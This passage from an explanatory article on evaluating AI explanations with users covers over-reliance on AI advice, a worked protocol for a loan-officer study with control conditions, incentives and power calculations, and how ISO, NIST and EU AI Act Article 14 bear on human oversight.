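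Findings about how people read explanations are the most likely to apply to newer models, which are at least as fluent and give people who trust them no more reason to open a link. The error rates will not apply, and some of the cues may not either. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will lose the sign that most often exposed GPT-3.5-turbo's mistakes, and the remaining errors will be harder to spot from the text alone.

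A more accurate model also changes which design gives the best average accuracy. With Theta right half the time, people were right on 52.6% of questions with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, those figures would become 69.2% and 74.2%. The explanation would then look like an improvement, although people would still accept 76.9% of the wrong answers with it and 68.2% without it. In practice, people would probably check a more accurate AI less and accept more right and wrong answers alike.

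## How to design an evaluation with users

The experiments described so far differ in who took part, how often the AI was wrong and what people stood to lose. Each of these can change the result, so evaluators have to choose all three to suit the system they are testing.

### Intended users, real tasks

Testing a tool with its intended users is an older idea than explainable AI. Under ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, designers should understand the users, their tasks and the setting they work in, test designs with users, and revise them in response. ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context. By that definition, an explanation is usable only for particular people, goals and contexts, so a chart that serves a loan officer well might mean nothing to the applicant.

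The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The first three principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when confidence in its output is high enough. A system could satisfy the first three principles without helping anyone catch a wrong answer. The fourth has more to do with calibration, because users don't have to recognise unsuitable cases that the system declines.

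Researchers disagree about how elaborate a test with users has to be. In *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) want convincing evidence that a system is learnable, usable and useful, but argue that testing a prototype cannot require a long series of large, complex experiments. In an earlier paper, *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, the same six researchers (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022) recommend small studies, each aimed at a limited hypothesis, with experienced practitioners working in realistic conditions. They report that a senior US official said the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments that cost too much, took too long and produced data that were obsolete on arrival.

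A small study can be convincing when the improvement is large. In one study, 18 operators on AWACS, an airborne surveillance and air-defence system, used a redesigned workstation. They had only about five hours with the new interface, compared with hundreds on the old one, but their results were still notably better than the archived results for the old one. Better discernment is harder to detect, because it shows up only when people disagree with the AI.

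### What novices and simulated AI can show

Most research on reliance falls well short of these principles. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices, such as lay people recruited online. Half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation.

Novices are suitable participants if the tool is for the public, and they can show what happens when people first learn a task. Their results are a poor guide to what loan officers or radiologists will do, and it isn't clear in which direction they mislead. Professionals know more, so they may notice a bad reason that a novice would miss, but they may also have less time for each case or more confidence in their own first answer. Professional knowledge is not always enough, either. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians followed a biased model's advice even when explanations showed that its reasons were irrelevant.

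In seven of the 22 studies, researchers simulated the AI by deciding what it would say. This lets them control precisely how often the AI is wrong and how obvious its mistakes are. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, every wrong route went through a wall. Such an experiment can show whether people use a warning sign when there is one, but not how often a real model's explanations contain one. To find that out, researchers need a real model that makes its own mistakes.

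An evaluation needs a realistic decision as well as realistic participants and a real model. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that research on clinical decision support concentrates too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance. All four assume that the user accepts or rejects an output that answers the same question as the user's decision, such as whether a patient has a disease. But if an AI predicts that a patient will get worse and the doctor has to choose a treatment, the doctor could choose well or badly whether or not they believe the prediction. The protocol below suits decisions where the AI and the user answer the same question, such as whether to approve a loan or what a scan shows.

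### A protocol for loan review

Suppose a group of banks wants to know whether a chart of feature weights helps loan officers tell right advice from wrong. The researchers first watch ten officers think aloud while using the interface, to find and fix anything confusing. They also hold what Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues call a premortem, a meeting of under an hour in which the team lists reasons the project might fail. Someone might point out that officers will behave differently if they think their employer will see their scores.

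**Participants.** The researchers recruit 160 working loan officers and assign them at random to four groups of 40. They record each officer's experience with lending, experience with AI tools, and confidence in their own ability at the task. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a survey of 83 papers, recommends recording all three because earlier experience and self-confidence can affect trust.

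The researchers collect 300 past loans with known outcomes that were not in the model's training data. The model's advice is wrong on 60 of them, or 20%, which matches its error rate in actual use. Each loan officer gets a random sample of 48 cases with correct advice and 12 with incorrect advice. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers estimate the rational benchmark for these cases to check that an explanation could improve accuracy.

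The pool of test cases can include only loans that a bank approved, since nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. A medical evaluation has a similar problem if only the patients who looked ill had a biopsy. A separate set of cases outside the model's intended range, such as self-employed applicants for a model trained on employees, would test whether the system follows NIST's principle of knowledge limits.

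**Conditions.** The groups differ only in what they see after their first decision.

| Group | What the screen adds | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Nothing | Measures how much a second look helps |
| Advice | The AI's recommendation | Measures the effect of advice |
| Advice and explanation | The recommendation and a chart of the weights for this applicant | Measures the effect of the explanation |
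| Advice and uninformative explanation | The recommendation and a chart of the model's average weights, the same for every applicant | Measures the effect of having any chart at all |

None of DARPA's four conditions had people working alone or seeing an uninformative explanation. The chart of average weights is accurate and resembles the real explanation, but it looks the same whether the advice is right or wrong. Random bars would be a worse comparison because officers might notice that they made no sense and trust the AI less as a result. For a scan, the equivalent of the chart is a heat map that highlights the most prominent object without using the model.

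**Each case.** For the first 50 cases, the procedure is:

1. The officer reads the file, approves or refuses the loan, and rates their confidence.
2. The screen adds whatever the officer's group receives.
3. The officer makes a final decision and rates their confidence again.
4. Officers who saw advice estimate the chance that it was right, as a percentage.

The software records the time spent on each step. After the final decision, officers give the percentage that measures their trust. Asking for it then keeps it from affecting that decision, though it may still make them more careful on the next case. A single question can't capture everything that trust involves, so officers also complete an established questionnaire after each sitting. The researchers don't change its wording, because even small changes can make such a questionnaire less valid. More than half of the papers in Vereschak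 and colleagues' survey that used a questionnaire with several questions had modified it.

Few real systems ask users for a first judgement before showing advice. Vereschak and colleagues found seven papers that tested working prototypes, and all seven prototypes showed their advice immediately. In the last ten cases, the officers therefore see the file, the advice and any explanation together. If the groups' final decisions differ in the same way as in the earlier cases, asking for a first judgement probably did not cause the difference.

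**What officers expect.** The researchers truthfully tell everyone who will see advice that it is right in about 80% of these cases. They randomize the order of the cases because an early mistake can have a lasting effect on trust. Some experimenters make the AI's first few recommendations correct so that people start with positive expectations. This may be reasonable for studying trust in general, but Vereschak and colleagues warn that it can bias the evaluation of a particular system.

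**Incentives.** By Lee and See's definition, trust requires that people stand to lose something, so an experiment has to put something at stake. Twelve of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed put nothing at stake, and only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies used real consequences, such as money or a delay after each mistake. Imaginary consequences do not always work. For example, participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

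In the loan study, officers start each sitting of 30 cases with a $150 bonus and lose $5 for every wrong final decision. Since the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, catching its mistakes earns an officer at most $1 per loan on average, equivalent to 100 seconds of work at $36 an hour. If officers get three-quarters of the decisions right, the bonuses will cost about $36,000 in total. The payments should match the outcome that the researchers plan to measure. If officers lost three times as much for approving a bad loan as for refusing a good one, they would do best to refuse anyone with more than a 25% chance of default, and a simple count of correct decisions would make them look worse than they were.

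The 60 cases take two hours at two minutes each, and the researchers split them between two days. More than a third of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed lasted an hour or less, with about 35 minutes of interaction. Most gave immediate feedback, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. In this study, officers learn the outcomes only after both sessions.

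Participants return a month later to judge 30 new cases. They judge ten without the AI, which shows whether they still remember anything the explanations taught them, true or false. They judge the other 20 with the same kind of screen as before. If half of each group received advice from an older, less accurate model for these 20, the researchers could also see whether participants' trust fell with the model's accuracy.

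**Analysis.** The researchers register their plan before collecting data. Their main outcome covers cases where officers disagree with the advice, and is the gap between how often they switch to right advice and how often they switch to wrong advice. The researchers compare this gap between the group given real explanations and the two other advised groups, using a statistical model that allows for differences between officers and between cases. They also report final accuracy, time, the Brier score of the trust estimates, and how often officers correct a mistake they shared with the AI.

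### Too few wrong answers

Researchers have few chances to observe over-reliance when the AI is accurate. If each user sees 30 cases and the AI is wrong in 20% of them, each user gets wrong advice only six times. If users follow wrong advice half the time, the over-reliance rate measured for one user has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

Even fewer cases are useful if the researchers count only those where the user's first answer was right. In the hundred cases, the user was right at first in 12 of the 20 where the AI was wrong, and wrong at first in 22 of the 80 where the AI was right. The table applies those rates to 30 cases, with the AI wrong in either 20% or 50% of them.

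| | AI wrong in 20% | AI wrong in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with wrong advice | 6 | 15 |
| User right at first, AI wrong | 3.6 | 9 |
| User wrong at first, AI right | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 65% | 31% |

Raising the AI's error rate gives more tests of over-reliance, but it also lowers how much users should trust the AI. At a 20% error rate, a user with no other information should follow the AI when the two disagree. Above about 31%, the same user should keep their own answer. Someone who notices the higher error rate and resists the advice is behaving sensibly, but researchers learn little from this about how that person would treat the more accurate system. Vereschak and colleagues also note that earlier work sets a minimum accuracy of 60% to 70% for studying trust, below which an experiment is more likely to be studying distrust.

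Telling users the AI's usual accuracy doesn't solve the problem if the experiment uses harder cases, as Cau and Spano's did.

Raising the AI's error rate also makes the main comparison only slightly more precise. In the 50 two-step cases of the loan study, an officer like the user in the hundred cases would disagree with right advice 11 times and with wrong advice 6 times, so 40 such officers would provide 440 tests with right advice and 240 with wrong advice. If they switch about half the time, the difference between two groups in the main outcome has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If the AI were wrong in half of the cases, the standard error would fall only to 5.1 points, because the extra cases of wrong advice would replace cases of right advice, which the comparison also needs.

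With a standard error of 5.7 points, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 16 points. For example, officers could follow right advice 58% of the time and wrong advice 42% of the time, instead of 50% for both. This improvement would add 2.7 right answers in the hundred cases. The real study would be somewhat less sensitive, since officers and cases vary in ways this calculation ignores.

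Small studies are much less precise. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues say that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the system's design. That rule is reasonable when the problem is an interface people can't work out how to use. But with ten officers in each group, the standard error would be about 11 points, and an explanation that improved discernment by 10 points would appear to have no benefit, or to do harm, about one time in five. A small study is therefore a good way to find faults in an interface, but a claim that the interface calibrates trust needs a much larger one.

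Adding users will not make the estimate precise enough if they all see the same few wrong answers. Suppose the amount by which an explanation changes the rate of following wrong advice varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone sees the same six wrong answers, this variation alone produces a standard error of about 6 points, however many people take part. Spreading the officers over 60 wrong answers reduces it to about 2 points, so the protocol draws each officer's cases from a larger pool.

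It is usually better to keep the real error rate and add officers and cases. Researchers who can't do this can raise the error rate equally in every group and tell participants the true figure, but their results will then apply to an AI of that accuracy.

### Who sets the pass mark

Suppose the loan study finds that explanations add 2.7 correct decisions per hundred. Neither that figure nor its p-value shows whether the banks should adopt the explanations. The 2018 scales by Hoffman and colleagues have the same limitation, since a satisfaction score of 30 out of 40 could be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Someone who knows what the system is for has to decide what results are good enough.

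One way to do this is to compare costs. If reading the chart takes an extra minute and a minute of an officer's time costs $1, the explanations cost $100 per hundred loans. A bank that loses an average of $200 on each wrong decision needs only half an extra right decision per hundred to break even. A lender that makes very small loans and loses $20 on each wrong decision needs five. The same result would pass at the first and fail at the second. (At the first bank, the pass mark is also far below what a study of 160 officers could detect, so a non-significant result would not be a reason to reject the explanations.)

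People who use such systems sometimes have their own minimum standards. One person told Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues that he would not use an AI system if he couldn't understand how it worked within ten attempts. Another would reject any new tool that didn't let people complete 85% of the key tasks successfully the first time they used it. These are demanding standards for learning and using a tool, but an interface could meet both and still lead people to follow its mistakes. A bank that cares about calibration therefore needs a separate limit on how often users do that.

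Researchers should set the pass mark before they see the results. When Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction scale, they accepted less agreement from two groups of raters than their cited threshold required, and a reader can't tell how much less they would have accepted.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this automation bias, and mentions in particular systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. They must also be able to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and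 proportionate".

People can be aware of a tendency and still not resist it. A loan officer could finish a training course, describe automation bias accurately and still approve most of the bad loans that the AI recommends. The protocol above would show how often this happens, but the paragraph does not prescribe any experiment.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

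Article 14, ISO 9241-210 and NIST's four principles set no maximum rate of over-reliance. A bank that wants a limit has to choose and justify one, and testing a strict limit takes many participants. Suppose the bank decides that explanations must not raise the rate at which officers switch to wrong advice by more than 3 percentage points. If the explanations make no difference to that rate, the bank would need nearly 600 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the explanations meet the limit.
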